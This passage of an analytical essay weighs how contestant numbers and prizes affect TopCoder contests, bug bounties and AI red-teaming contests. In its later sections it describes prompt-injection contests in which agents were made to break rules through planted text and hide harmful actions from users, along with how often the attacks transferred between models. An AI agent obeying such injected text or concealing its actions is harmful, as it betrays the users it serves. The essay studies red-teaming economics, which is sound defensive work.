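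Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, used the differences in room size to measure the effect of extra rivals. Room sizes differed partly because attendance rarely divided evenly into groups of 20, and partly because some registrants didn't show up. They had not seen the problems and didn't know whom they would face, so they were not avoiding strong opponents. From 2004, TopCoder also assigned people to rooms at random.

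The data cover 645 problems from 2001 to 2007 and 9,661 combinations of a room and a problem. Boudreau and colleagues compared rooms working on the same problem and adjusted for differences in the competitors' skill ratings. The overall average score was 283 points, and each additional competitor lowered a room's average by 4.6 points. Going from 15 competitors to 20 therefore lowered a room's average by about 23 points, or 8 per cent of the overall average.

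The lottery formula predicts that each person's effort would fall by 24 per cent over the same range. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a 24 per cent drop in effort may lower a programmer's score by more or less than 24 per cent. Still, the room's total score rose by about 23 per cent when the number of people rose by a third. TopCoder's clients would gain little from that increase because everyone was solving the same problem, but a red-teaming organiser would gain more if the extra people found different flaws.

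Boudreau and colleagues also checked whether scores were lower in larger rooms because competitors attacked each other's work. After the programming phase, anyone could submit a test case to make a rival's program fail, and larger rooms had more people who might do this. But average scores from before these challenges were also lower in larger rooms, by 4.7 points per additional competitor, almost the same as the drop in final scores.

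The effect also appeared in contests without cash prizes, where each additional competitor lowered the average score by 5.7 points. TopCoder publishes ratings that some employers use in hiring, and many members care about their rank, so a larger room can reduce people's chances of recognition as well as of winning money.

Almost every room had between 15 and 20 competitors, so the study provides limited evidence about contests with hundreds of entrants. If scores kept falling by 4.6 points per competitor, the average would reach zero with about 80 people, so the decline must eventually slow. The study also can't show whether larger contests discourage people from signing up, because competitors registered before TopCoder put them in rooms.

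### When the problem is uncertain

An additional competitor lowered the best score in a room by less than it lowered the average. The best score fell by 0.9 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. This fits the argument that a larger group gives the organiser more separate chances of an exceptional result.

Boudreau and colleagues expected this benefit to be greater when nobody knows in advance how best to solve a problem. They measured this uncertainty using TopCoder's classification of problems into 16 fields of knowledge. About half the problems belonged to a single field and usually had a standard solution method. In one of these, programmers had to work out how many playing cards would build a bridge of a given length, and 82 per cent of the 264 submissions were correct. Problems that combined several fields were less predictable. One about basketball tactics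 drew on geometry, graph theory and other mathematics, and only 47 of the 338 people who opened it solved it.

The table shows how many points each additional competitor added or removed.

| Type of problem | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| All problems | −4.6 | −0.9 |
| One field of knowledge | −8.1 | −5.5 |
| Several fields | −2.3 | +2.2 |

Adding competitors lowered the best score on problems from a single field and raised it slightly, by 2.2 points, on problems that combined several fields. The difference between these two effects is statistically clear, but the gain is not. The published standard errors imply a margin of error of roughly 4 points either way for the gain, if the estimates for the two types of problem are close to independent.

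The best scores that Boudreau and colleagues report also look odd. The best score in a room averaged 314, only about 30 points above the overall average, although individual scores had a standard deviation of about 300. With about 18 people in a room, the best score should usually be much further above the average. Either the published summary contains an error or the measure is not quite what its name suggests, so the results for average scores are safer to rely on.

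If the pattern is real, it supports using small groups for routine work, such as trying known jailbreaks on a new model, and larger ones for finding new kinds of attack. TopCoder's problems were more predictable than either task in that staff tried to solve each one before the contest, and competitors earned points for complete solutions. Red-teamers may spend weeks looking for a flaw that doesn't exist, or find several that no one expected.

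### Strong and weak competitors

The fall in average scores hides differences between competitors. *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments* (Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti, 2015) studied 2,775 people in 755 TopCoder rooms between 2005 and 2007. All the contests offered cash prizes, and TopCoder assigned people to rooms at random.

In one estimate, when a room grew from 17 competitors to 19, the scores of the least skilled people hardly changed, those of people with middling skill fell, and those of the most skilled rose. Only about 5 per cent of the observations were in the most skilled group.

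Boudreau and colleagues explain this with an earlier model of contests between people of unequal ability. Weak competitors have little chance of winning whether they face 16 rivals or 18. Middling competitors have many close rivals, so adding another makes them less likely to win and makes extra effort less worthwhile. The strongest can win a small contest without trying very hard, but must work harder to stay ahead in a larger one.

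*Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers* reaches a similar conclusion in theory. It corrects mistakes in Terwiesch and Xu's model, which had predicted that everyone would work less as more people entered, and shows that some highly expert people may work harder because more entrants raise the standard they have to beat. If that happens in red teaming, an organiser who cares only about the best finding loses less from weaker incentives than the average entrant's behaviour would suggest.

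Luck can also change how contestants respond to more competitors. In the model in *On the Role of Group Size in Tournaments*, by List, van Soest and colleagues, effort rises with the number of contestants if very good luck is common and falls if it is rare. One explanation is that when many people are lucky, the leaders finish close together and a little extra effort can decide the winner. Boudreau and colleagues report that laboratory and field tests closely matched this theory. People might therefore keep working in a crowded contest if the prize is for the most breaks and many finish with similar totals, but they might not if the prize usually goes to one brilliant and unlikely discovery.

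Some of TopCoder's competitors would probably have worked without a chance of a reward. In Boudreau and colleagues' statistical model of the scores, someone with nothing to win would still score 138 points, about half the average. Extra rivals don't reduce the effort that doesn't depend on a reward, which is another reason to admit more people when a contest attracts enthusiasts.

The fitted model also suggests that grouping people by skill can help. Splitting one pool into four equal divisions raised the predicted scores of the best people in the top division by about 1,500 points. Predicted scores fell for people near the bottom of each division, because they no longer had weaker rivals close behind them. An organiser could use divisions to admit many people without making them all compete against each other, but this requires skill ratings like TopCoder's, which were based on each person's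 past contest results.

### The organiser's costs

None of these studies measured the headcount cost, *k*, or the effort-linked cost, *a*. Boudreau and colleagues mention in a footnote that an organiser might restrict entry to save on running and judging a contest, but they don't estimate the saving. Automated tests probably made each extra entry in the algorithm contests cheap to score. TopCoder used panels of three expert reviewers for some of its other contests, where each extra entry would have cost more to judge.

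The only cost the 2015 study includes is prize money. TopCoder paid prizes in each room, so it would have spent less by putting the same people in fewer, larger rooms. In a simulation, Boudreau and colleagues increased the room size from 14 to 25. The average score fell by 41 points, while the maximum score rose by 386. When they put the savings into larger prizes for the remaining rooms, the average rose by 113 points and the maximum by 1,096.

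The reported saving of 56 per cent of prize spending appears to be a mistake. With 25 people to a room instead of 14, TopCoder would need 56 per cent as many rooms, which saves 44 per cent. The simulated maximum should also be treated with caution, because it comes from the fitted model and includes room sizes that the data don't cover. In the 2011 study, which used scores from actual rooms, extra competitors had no clear effect on the best result.

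Innovation Growth Lab, which lists the 2015 study in its database of trials, gives the intervention's costs as "Not available".

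## What bug bounty records show about adding researchers

Bug bounty records cover real flaws and larger crowds than the laboratory experiments did. But it's hard to tell from them what one more researcher contributes, because researchers in a public bounty choose where to search, so their number may depend on how promising a target looks. TopCoder avoided this by assigning its competitors to rooms.

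### Bugs and researchers in 35 programmes

*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) uses data from 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a platform that hosts bounties for other organisations. The data include the date and amount of each reward paid to researchers from the platform's launch in late 2013 to February 2016. Another 45 public programmes did not publish these details, and HackerOne did not disclose how many private programmes it hosted.

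Across the 35 programmes, the number of bugs grew roughly as the number of researchers raised to the power 1.10, so a programme with twice as many researchers had about 2.14 times as many bugs, or 7 per cent more per researcher. Total effort in the lottery contest, by contrast, hardly grows after the first few dozen entrants.

Maillart and colleagues also counted how many bugs each researcher found in each programme. Most found few, and a small number found many. According to their fitted curve, of every 100 researchers with more than five bugs, about 32 had more than ten and about 10 had more than 20. Very high counts were rare enough for the average to settle at a finite number, and the counts stopped at a maximum. This is what they mean when they conclude that each researcher can expect to find only a bounded number of bugs in one programme. The maximum is unclear because the paper gives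 it as about 40 in the text and about 400 in a figure caption.

Researchers also vary widely around this average. If the fitted curve held from the first bug onwards, the most productive tenth of researchers would find about 41 per cent of the bugs. More recent figures from the Chrome browser's bug bounty programme also imply a low average. Google (2025) reports receiving 337 unique, valid bug reports for Chrome in 2024 and rewarding 137 researchers, or about two and a half reports per rewarded researcher.

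### Why Maillart and colleagues recommend new researchers

Their explanation draws on a 1999 theory of software testing by Brady, Anderson and Ball. Each researcher tests a program in ways that reflect their skills and habits. Once they run out of ideas, they have a much harder time finding more bugs in that program, while a newcomer with different habits may find some quickly.

Programmes on HackerOne tended to pay more for later bugs, but not enough to make up for the difficulty of finding them. In a single programme, a researcher with ten bugs had earned about 25 times as much as a researcher with one, but only about one-seventieth as many researchers reached ten bugs. Multiplying these ratios gives an expected payoff about 65 per cent lower at the tenth bug than at the first. When Maillart and colleagues counted each person's bugs across all programmes, the expected payoff was about 55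 per cent higher at the tenth bug. Researchers therefore do better by spreading their searches over several programmes.

Bug bounty records show researchers moving on from programmes. Most programmes received a burst of reports within weeks of launch. The weekly number then declined, reaching about a fifth of its initial level after a year. Twitter's programme was an exception and received reports at an almost constant rate. In a separate regression, each new programme launched in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing programme.

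Maillart and colleagues therefore advise organisers to put more effort into recruiting newcomers than into keeping researchers who have already done well. They also suggest drawing researchers' attention to major software updates, which create new flaws to find. They criticise Uber for using its bounty to select permanent security staff, because people who don't expect a job offer may lose interest and the programme may attract fewer newcomers.

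However, the records don't include hours worked. Someone who stops after three bugs may have run out of ideas or found a better-paid programme. Only new people will help if researchers have run out of ideas, but a higher reward might bring back those who left for better pay.

### Why the researcher count can mislead

The near-proportional relationship between researchers and bugs could appear even if additional researchers contributed very little. Suppose that researchers move between programmes until each can expect to find two bugs wherever they search. A programme with 50 bugs to find would attract 25 researchers, and one with 500 would attract 250. Across programmes, the number of bugs found would then be proportional to the number of researchers, but a 26th researcher at the smaller programme might find no bugs that the other 25 would have missed.

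Maillart and colleagues worked from reward records, so they probably also missed researchers who never earned a reward. In the earlier example of a system with 100 equally findable flaws, if every researcher sent one valid report, about 63 of the first 100 researchers would earn a reward, and about 87 of 200 would. Doubling the number of researchers would add only 37 per cent more bugs. But the records would omit the unsuccessful researchers, whose numbers grow fastest, and would list 63 researchers with 63 bugs, then 87 researchers with 87 bugs.

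The power of 1.10 is therefore a fair description of how programmes differ, but an organiser can't use it to predict the effect of sending more invitations. To measure that effect, a platform would have to randomly vary the number of invitations across similar programmes.

### Duplicate reports

Duplicate submissions indicate more directly how much researchers' findings overlap. *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (Cuevas, Hogan and colleagues, 2021) puts them at 30 to 40 per cent of submissions to bounty programmes, though the figure appears to come from earlier work rather than the paper's own measurements.

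The next report is less likely to be new than the average report so far, because earlier researchers have reported the flaws that are easiest to find. In the example with 100 flaws, if 30 per cent of valid reports so far have been duplicates, the next valid report has a 47 per cent chance of being new. If 40 per cent have been duplicates, the chance is 32 per cent.

These chances assume that the duplicate rate covers only valid reports. If it covers all submissions, the next valid report is even less likely to be new. An analysis of public HackerOne programmes by Zhao, Laszka and Grossklags (2017) found that only about 25 per cent of submissions were valid. Suppose this figure excludes duplicates and, of every 100 submissions, 25 are new and valid, 35 are duplicates and 40 are wrong or irrelevant. Duplicates then make up 58 per cent of the reports that describe real flaws, and the next such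 report would have only a 12 per cent chance of being new. Estimates of what one more researcher adds can therefore differ fourfold depending on which submissions the published duplicate rate includes.

Duplicates also discourage researchers. Cuevas and colleagues note that people may spend weeks on a bug and earn nothing because somebody else reported it first, which pushes them towards new programmes with easier bugs. Working in teams might reduce the overlap. In focus groups with the top five teams from a student hacking competition, Cuevas and colleagues found that members divided the puzzles by specialty, which reduced repeated work. But those teams were dividing puzzles the organisers had set in advance, whereas bounty hunters don't know where the flaws are.

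A new researcher who looks in different places will produce fewer duplicates than these averages suggest. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of the programmes for the Chromium and Firefox browsers, finds that outside researchers discover different kinds of flaws from the companies' security teams. This supports Maillart and colleagues' view that people with different backgrounds complement each other, although the study compares outsiders with employees rather than with other outsiders. It also finds that attackers exploit different kinds of flaws from those outside researchers report, so new discoveries don't always address the most pressing risks.

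The same study measures how hard a flaw is to find by the chance that someone will rediscover it. By that measure, a duplicate report can still be useful to the organiser, because an attacker could probably also find a flaw that several researchers found independently. After the first few reports of a flaw, though, further reports add little except triage work.

### Who joins a bounty programme

An additional researcher's contribution also depends on what attracted that person. Jo (2020), in *Hackers' self-selection in crowdsourced bug bounty programs*, followed 156 public HackerOne programmes from January 2015 to February 2019. Some published detailed rules on rewards and which systems researchers could test, while others left much of this to their own discretion. Programmes changed their rules over time, so Jo could compare the same programme before and after its rules became more detailed.

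Programmes received an average of 6.4 valid reports a month. Publishing a detailed reward structure was associated with 1.6 more reports a month, and publishing a detailed description of what researchers could test was associated with 2.2 more. Jo then tried to account for the possibility that programmes rewrote their rules in response to the number of reports. She used company takeovers and a new European law on payment services, which might lead a company to change its rules without directly affecting hackers. The estimates fell to 0.9 and 1.6 more reports a month, but they are still uncertain because publicity about a takeover could itself attract hackers.

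More detailed rules were also associated with lower average HackerOne scores among the people whose reports were accepted. These scores reflect hackers' experience, the validity of their past reports and the severity of the bugs they found. The link was clear for the length of the rules and for details about rewards, but not for the description of what to test. The number of top-ranked hackers barely changed. Jo concludes that clearer rules mostly attract less successful hackers, while top hackers respond less to them.

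That may still be good for the organiser, since the additional reports were valid and the strongest participants stayed. But it depends on how many additional invalid reports also came in, which Jo could not observe. If one submission in four is valid, 1.6 more valid reports a month would mean 6.4 more submissions to triage. At $100 each, triage would cost $640 a month, or $400 per additional valid report. The cost would be higher if the newcomers were less accurate than average.

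Jo also finds that participants' average scores rise as programmes get older, while the number of valid reports falls. Two programmes with the same number of active researchers may therefore have researchers of very different ability, and an organiser who compares their results will confuse the effect of ability with the effect of the number of researchers.

### When Google raised its rewards

A change at Google shows how researchers respond to pay rather than to the number of participants. In July 2024 the company raised the top reward in its main bounty programme from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards for the least important systems hardly changed. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* compares the 18 months before the change with July to December 2024, using 957 distinct bugs from 487 researchers. It also follows two other Google programmes whose published rewards stayed the same.

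The table gives monthly averages for bugs. The figures for valuable bugs follow from the shares that the study reports.

| | Before the increase | After the increase |
|---|---|---|
| All bugs | 35.4 | 48.3 |
| Bugs in the most important systems | about 0.3 | about 3.3 |
| Bugs from reports of exceptional merit | about 1.5 | about 5.6 |
| Average reward per bug | $1,507 | $4,175 |

The total rose by 37 per cent, compared with 11 per cent in the two other programmes. But a test for a sudden jump in July 2024, allowing for the existing trend, could not rule out chance. The rise also disappears when the study leaves out bugs in Google's cloud products, which got their own programme and publicity in October 2024. The increases in bugs affecting the most important systems and in reports of exceptional merit remain, so the evidence for a rise in valuable bugs is stronger than the evidence for a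 rise in the total.

Part of the rise in the top category may come from relabelling, because Google's reward table divided its systems into different categories after the change. The share of bugs in ordinary Google applications fell by about half at the same time. The study suggests that researchers turned from these bugs to more valuable ones, though some relabelling could produce the same pattern. Relabelling should have less effect on reviewers' judgements of merit.

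Established researchers accounted for much of the increase in valuable bugs. The number of newcomers each month stayed about the same, and the vast majority never found a bug. But a small group who joined after rewards rose found many more in their first six months than earlier newcomers had. None of the most productive newcomers had moved from Google's other two programmes. They may have come from other companies' bounties, or may have worked harder because the rewards were higher.

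To explain this, the study distinguishes professionals, for whom bounties are a major source of income, from people who come across bugs while using Google's products. Higher pay gives professionals a reason to search harder or switch programmes. People who find bugs by chance need enough money to make writing a report worthwhile, but paying them more than that won't lead them to find more bugs.

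The study estimates that doubling the average reward would raise the total number of bugs by about 20 per cent and more than double the number of the most valuable bugs. These estimates are rough because the average reward also depends on which bugs people happen to find. It rose by 76 per cent even in the two programmes whose reward tables did not change.

The increase was expensive. Multiplying the number of bugs by the average reward gives monthly payments of about $53,000 before the change and $202,000 afterwards. The difference is about $11,500 for each additional bug, which includes the higher rewards Google paid for bugs that researchers would have found anyway. Recruiting more researchers at the old rates would have avoided those higher rewards, but most newcomers would have added reports to triage without finding new bugs.

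### More people or more pay

Maillart and colleagues compare programmes with more and fewer researchers, while the Google study shows what happened when pay rose and the number of newcomers stayed roughly constant. More people may find more bugs, and higher pay may also make existing participants more productive. Maillart and colleagues also find that programmes with higher bounties generally receive more reports, so their results give no reason to keep rewards low.

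The evidence conflicts on researchers who have already taken part. Maillart and colleagues advise organisers to concentrate on recruitment because established researchers find it increasingly hard to discover more bugs in the same programme. At Google, however, established researchers contributed much of the improvement once the rewards were high enough. At least some of them could have done more before the rewards rose, so low output from an experienced participant isn't good evidence that they have run out of ideas.

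The conflict is smaller than it looks because Google keeps changing its software, which gives established researchers new code to search. They would probably run out of bugs sooner in a programme with a fixed target. Even at Google, the number of especially valuable bugs seems to have tapered off in late 2025, perhaps because researchers had already found the easier ones. The cause is uncertain, though, since by then Google had added AI products to its bounties and other companies had raised their rewards.

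Google's experience also means that higher rewards and more participants are only partly interchangeable. The higher reward brought in a few very productive people without enlarging the intake, so an organiser who judged it by the number of new participants would have missed most of its benefit. Inviting hundreds more people at the old reward might have enlarged the intake without reaching the same professionals.

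The main data in all these studies come from before AI tools became common in bug hunting. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* predicts that bounty programmes will place less value on the number of possible flaws reported and more on reports that include a reliable way to reproduce the flaw or a tested fix. Researchers who use a language model to generate ideas may take longer to run out of them, and so find more bugs each. But if most researchers use the same few models, each additional person would bring less of the variety that Maillart and colleagues value.

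## What AI red-teaming contests report about entrants, attempts and judging

AI red-teaming contests can count people who search and find nothing, because every attempt goes through the organiser's platform. Bug bounty records usually omit these people. Gray Swan has published detailed counts for two contests held on its Arena, the Agent Red Teaming Challenge of spring 2025 and the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena of late 2025.

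### Two contests in figures

In the 30-day Agent Red Teaming Challenge, contestants tried to make AI agents running on 22 models break their rules in 44 scenarios. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports almost 2,000 participants, about 1.8 million attempts and over 62,000 breaks. Croft, in *Agent Red-Teaming*, also gives nearly 2,000 participants, while Gray Swan (2025) mentions "thousands of red-teamers" in its summary of the results.

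The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena lasted three weeks and used 41 scenarios and 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action without revealing it in its reply to the user. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact copies of text aimed at the same model and scenario before counting.

| | Agent Red Teaming Challenge | Indirect Prompt Injection Arena |
|---|---|---|
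| Entrants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Submissions | not published | 67,634 |
| Breaks | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prize pool | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Attempts per entrant | about 900 | 585 |
| Attempts per break | about 29 | about 31 |
| Prize money per entrant | about $86 | about $86 |
| Prize money per break | about $2.77 | about $4.63 |

Entrants made more attempts each in the first contest, but they also had more time. The average entrant made about 30 attempts per day in the first contest and 28 in the second.

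The second contest had 464 entrants, about 7 per cent of the more than 6,600 members Gray Swan reported for the Arena in October 2025.

The published figures don't include hours worked. If an average attempt took one minute, the 1.8 million attempts in the first contest took 30,000 hours. At $50 an hour, that effort would be worth $1.5 million, almost nine times the prize pool. Even at 10 seconds an attempt, it would be worth $250,000, still more than the prize pool. In the lottery contest model, total effort never exceeds the prize, so contestants probably valued their time at much less than $50 an hour or wanted something besides the money. Gray Swan offered the top ten fast-tracked job interviews at the company and at the UK AI Security Institute. It has also run a weekly challenge with no prize money.

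### Why two contests cannot establish a rule

The first contest had about 4.3 times as much prize money as the second and about 4.3 times as many entrants, so both offered about $86 in prizes per entrant. This doesn't show that every extra $86 attracts one more person, because the contests differed in too many other ways to tell how the money affected turnout. The first ran nine days longer and let contestants attack an agent directly in conversation as well as through planted text. The second used newer models and usually required concealment.

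Gray Swan's *Latest News* reports that sponsorship from Google DeepMind and Anthropic raised the first contest's prize pool to $170,000 while the contest was under way, so some people had probably entered when it was smaller.

Two contests are too few to show how the number of entrants depends on the prize, since a straight line and many curves would fit both. In the lottery contest model with free entry, the number of entrants rises with the square root of the prize, so a prize 4.3 times as large should attract about 2.1 times as many people. That would raise the number of entrants from 464 to about 960, less than half the actual number. The formula may be wrong for these contests, or the first one may have had better publicity or an easier task. Sponsors may also offer larger prizes for contests that they expect to draw more entrants.

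The prize money per break is just as hard to interpret. It was $2.77 in the first contest and $4.63 in the second, although about 3 per cent of attempts succeeded in both. Most of the difference arose because contestants made more attempts per dollar of prize money in the first contest.

Published success rates also use different units. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* divides successes by user sessions and gives an average of 12.7 per cent for the first contest. Gray Swan divides breaks by chats and gets between 1.5 and 6.5 per cent, depending on the model. An average can't be higher than the highest model's rate, so the two calculations must be counting different things. Organisers need to know what one "attempt" includes before they use such figures to budget for computing.

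### How Gray Swan divided the prizes

The rules on Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* page split the $171,800 into five parts. New scenarios appeared in four weekly waves.

| Prize | Amount | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| Most breaks | $86,000 | The leaders in each of the first three waves, and the top 100 overall |
| Shared pots | $45,000 | Everyone with a break, in proportion to their number of breaks |
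| First to break a model | $25,800 | The first person to succeed in all of a wave's scenarios on one model, at $300 a time |
| Over-refusals | $10,000 | The 20 people who found the most harmless requests that models refused, at $500 each |
| Newcomers | $5,000 | The first 50 new users to achieve a break, at $100 each |

Someone with a tenth of the breaks gets a tenth of a shared pot, whereas in a lottery contest they would have a one-in-ten chance of winning all of it. Both dilute incentives in the same way, because each break is worth less when other people achieve more of them. In Gray Swan's example, 3,000 breaks would share a $15,000 pot at $5 each.

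The other prizes gave people a reason to work even if they had no chance of leading the overall ranking. Someone who joined in the third week could still win that week's prizes, and newcomers could compete for $5,000 that experienced contestants were not eligible to win.

Only 161 people won money, or about 8 per cent of entrants. The top ten together won about $53,700, or 31 per cent of the pool. First place in the overall ranking paid $2,000. Among the top ten, the fourth-place finisher won the most in total, $9,262.

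The five leaders tied at 924 breaks, and Gray Swan ranked them by speed. The rules counted at most one break per person for each combination of model and scenario, so breaking all 44 scenarios on 21 of the 22 models would score 924. The five had almost nothing left to break, so the number of scenarios limited their effort much as a limit on attempts would.

### What attempts and judging cost

Every attempt costs money for inference, whether or not the contestant submits it. An agent may use its tools several times before it replies, so a single attempt can require several calls to the model. Inference for the first contest would have cost $36,000 at 2 cents an attempt, or $180,000 at 10 cents, which is more than the prize pool. For the second contest, it would have cost between about $5,400 and $27,000 at the same prices.

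Gray Swan forbids scripts and bots on the Arena and requires contestants to write their attacks by hand. The company gives fairness as the reason, but the rule must also limit the computing bill, since a script could make more attempts in a day than a person makes in a month. Outages can limit computing too. Dziemian and colleagues mention that one of the 13 models was temporarily unavailable mid-contest, and its count of breaks stopped rising.

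A contest incurs judging costs only for the attempts that entrants submit. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, contestants could read the agent's reply before deciding whether to submit an attempt, so only 67,634 of the 271,588 attempts had to be judged. In seven of the 41 scenarios, a program alone could check whether the attack had worked. The other 34 required a language model to assess the reply, which costs more.

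Human judging would have been unaffordable even if done only on request. At 12 minutes per submission and $100 an hour, it would have cost the second contest about $1.35 million, nearly 34 times its prize pool. Judging every attempt would have cost $5.4 million.

Only about 13 per cent of submissions were breaks, which left nearly 59,000 failed attempts for the judges to reject. If the judges wrongly accepted even 1 per cent of these, there would be about 590 false breaks, or 7 per cent of the published total. After the first contest, researchers used a stricter automatic judge to filter the breaks before building a test set from them.

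Human judges handled only appeals. In the first contest, a successful appeal counted from the time of the original submission, so winners of the prizes for being first couldn't be sure of their money until the appeals were decided. Even rare appeals can be expensive. If contestants appealed one in a hundred decisions in a contest with 67,634 submissions, the reviews would cost about $13,500 at the same 12 minutes per appeal and $100 an hour.

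The organiser may also pay for more computing after the contest. Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks and tried them on 15 models, but skipped attacks that needed images on the four models that couldn't read them. This took about 39,000 further runs, or one for every seven attempts in the contest. They selected at most nine attacks for each combination of model and scenario, so a contest with twice as many successful attacks would not have required twice as many runs.

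### A few entrants did most of the work

The 50 most active people in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, about 11 per cent of entrants, accounted for roughly 88 per cent of attempts, submissions and breaks. The table shows the figures for each group.

| | 50 most active entrants | Other 414 entrants |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | about 239,000 | about 32,600 |
| Attempts each | about 4,780 | about 79 |
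| Breaks | about 7,600 | about 1,040 |
| Breaks each | about 152 | about 2.5 |

Breaks were far more concentrated here than bugs were on HackerOne, where Maillart and colleagues' fitted curve implies that the most productive tenth of researchers find about 41 per cent of bugs. Breaks were also unevenly spread in the Agent Red Teaming Challenge, where the top ten entrants, about half a per cent of the total, achieved 8,955 breaks, or about 14 per cent of all breaks.

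The top 50 participants had about the same share of breaks as of attempts, so their attempts succeeded about as often as other people's. They had more breaks mainly because they made 60 times as many attempts. Dziemian and colleagues instead attribute the concentration to a small number of skilled participants. The top 50 may still have been more skilled, if they spent more of their time on the hardest models.

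Whether the other 414 people were worth admitting depends on how much each entrant costs the organiser. At $200 each, they would have cost $82,800, or about $80 for each of their breaks. If registration is mostly automatic and costs $1 a person, that falls to about 40 cents per break. An open website can therefore afford many nearly inactive entrants, but a programme that interviews or vets people cannot.

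Nobody knew beforehand who the best 50 entrants would be, so an organiser could not have saved this money by inviting only them. OpenAI admits people to its biology bounty in stages. It chose the first cohort from a list of trusted testers and from new applicants. People it turned down may join a later cohort without applying again. An organiser who admits people in stages can see how active the first group is before paying to vet more.

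### Attempts, attackers and success rates

In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, breaks against each model rose roughly linearly with attempts. After several thousand attempts, the next hundred were about as likely to succeed as the first hundred. For a few models, breaks became more frequent after somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, perhaps because someone had found an effective approach and was reusing it.

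This is compatible with the idea that searchers run out of flaws to find, because the contest kept counting breaks in scenarios that people had already broken. Anyone with a working attack could reword it slightly and add another break, and a second person could succeed in the same scenario. The organisers also added new scenarios during the contest. A count of scenarios broken for the first time would have levelled off, at the latest when every scenario had been broken.

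The straight line also describes what the same group of people did over time. It doesn't show how many attempts they would have made in a larger or smaller contest, so it isn't evidence for or against incentive dilution.

To check whether some models looked weak only because more people had attacked them, Dziemian and colleagues compared the success rate of attacks on each model with its number of attackers, and found no clear link. The comparison is a fairly good test of that, but much less useful for choosing the number of entrants. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, a range too narrow to show what would happen with 20 or 1,000. The success rate is also an average per attempt, so it might stay the same even if twice as many attackers found twice as many flaws.

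The contest had 464 entrants, but most of the 13 models had only 130 to 160 attackers each, so each developer got about a third of the entrants. The average entrant tried about four models. The platform helped to spread entrants evenly by hiding the models' names, listing the models in a different random order for each person and selecting the first on the list by default.

### Why more breaks need not mean more flaws

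The 62,000 breaks in the Agent Red Teaming Challenge cover at most 968 combinations of a model and a scenario, an average of about 64 breaks per combination. The second contest had at most 533 combinations and an average of at least 16 breaks per combination. Most breaks therefore repeated a result the organiser already had, though some may have reached it in a different way.

The total number of breaks can be a misleading measure of how many weaknesses a model has. In the second contest, contestants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro almost 1,700 times and Claude Opus 4.5 about 60 times, so Gemini had nearly 30 times as many breaks. But across the 37 scenarios that Dziemian and colleagues compared, contestants broke Gemini in all 37 and Claude in 13. By that measure, Gemini had less than three times as many weaknesses.

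One idea can also produce breaks in many scenarios. Among the 2,679 selected attacks, Dziemian and colleagues found 63 that differed only slightly from each other. One person wrote all of them, and together they worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Fixing the underlying weakness might stop all 63, so counting them as 63 flaws would greatly exaggerate what the contest found.

The five groups of this kind contained only 117 attacks, about 4 per cent of the selection. The other 96 per cent may not all be different, because the search covered only attacks that worked in at least three scenarios and so left out near-copies within a single scenario. It also compared attacks by their wording, so it could miss those that exploit the same weakness in different words.

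Some breaks are partly luck, because a model can respond differently to the same text. Dziemian and colleagues reran the selected attacks on the models those attacks had broken, and many failed. During the contest, the organisers had the resources to test each attack only once. Someone who sends slightly different versions of a weak attack often enough will therefore eventually break a model, even without finding anything new.

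One break against a resistant model may be more useful to an organiser than dozens against a weak one, because it is more likely to work on other models too. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, also worked on each of the other models 44 to 81 per cent of the time. Attacks that had worked on weaker models seldom worked on the most resistant ones.

About 76 per cent of the prize money in the Agent Red Teaming Challenge depended on how many breaks a person achieved, even if someone else had already broken the same model in the same scenario. Another 15 per cent was for being first. Gray Swan was stricter about over-refusals, where each of a person's entries had to be meaningfully different from their others, regardless of the model or scenario.

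Paying for repeated breaks makes sense if the organiser wants data. CAISI, a US government centre that helped to analyse the second contest, says in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that it will use the attack data to improve its own security tests. Many different attacks on one scenario help with that, but the value of each further repeat falls quickly. The test set from the first contest uses at most five attacks for each combination of model and scenario, and contains 4,700 in all, fewer than 8 per cent of the breaks.

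### Contests in 2026

According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Gray Swan held further rounds of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena in the first quarter of 2026 and then in April, June, July and August. The report doesn't give the number of entrants or attempts, or the prize money, for any of them. With those figures, the rounds would be better evidence than the two contests above, because they share a platform and a type of task, but comparisons would still have to allow for new models and scenarios in each round.

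Gray Swan launched its $300,000 October 2026 contest alongside a redesigned Arena meant to attract people of all backgrounds. The Beam report describes a three-week public bounty on indirect prompt injection, in which contestants attack models inside the software that runs them as agents in real products. The $300,000 contest would need almost 3,500 entrants to match the earlier average of $86 per entrant. That is nearly a quarter of the Arena's community of about 15,000.

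Gray Swan's prize pools have ranged from $20,000, for a 2025 contest on dangerous reasoning, to $300,000, for one in October 2026. If the company published the number of entrants for every contest, outsiders could see how turnout has varied with the prize, though they would still need to separate the effect of the money from that of the community's growth.

CrowdStrike's *Agents of Chaos* (2026) announced a competition with a $100,000 prize pool, run as an online game for "anyone who can type". The game aims to teach security staff how people manipulate AI agents. An organiser with that aim benefits from having many entrants, even if most of them find nothing new.

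### Costs that organisers do not publish

The organisers of these contests publish their prize pools but not what they spend on running the contests, including the cost of building scenarios, computing, automatic judging, registering entrants, answering their questions and checking that winners can legally receive money. They also don't publish the number of appeals or the staff time spent reviewing them. Anthropic published an estimate of the hours that people spent on its first classifier bounty, but not what the bounty cost to run.

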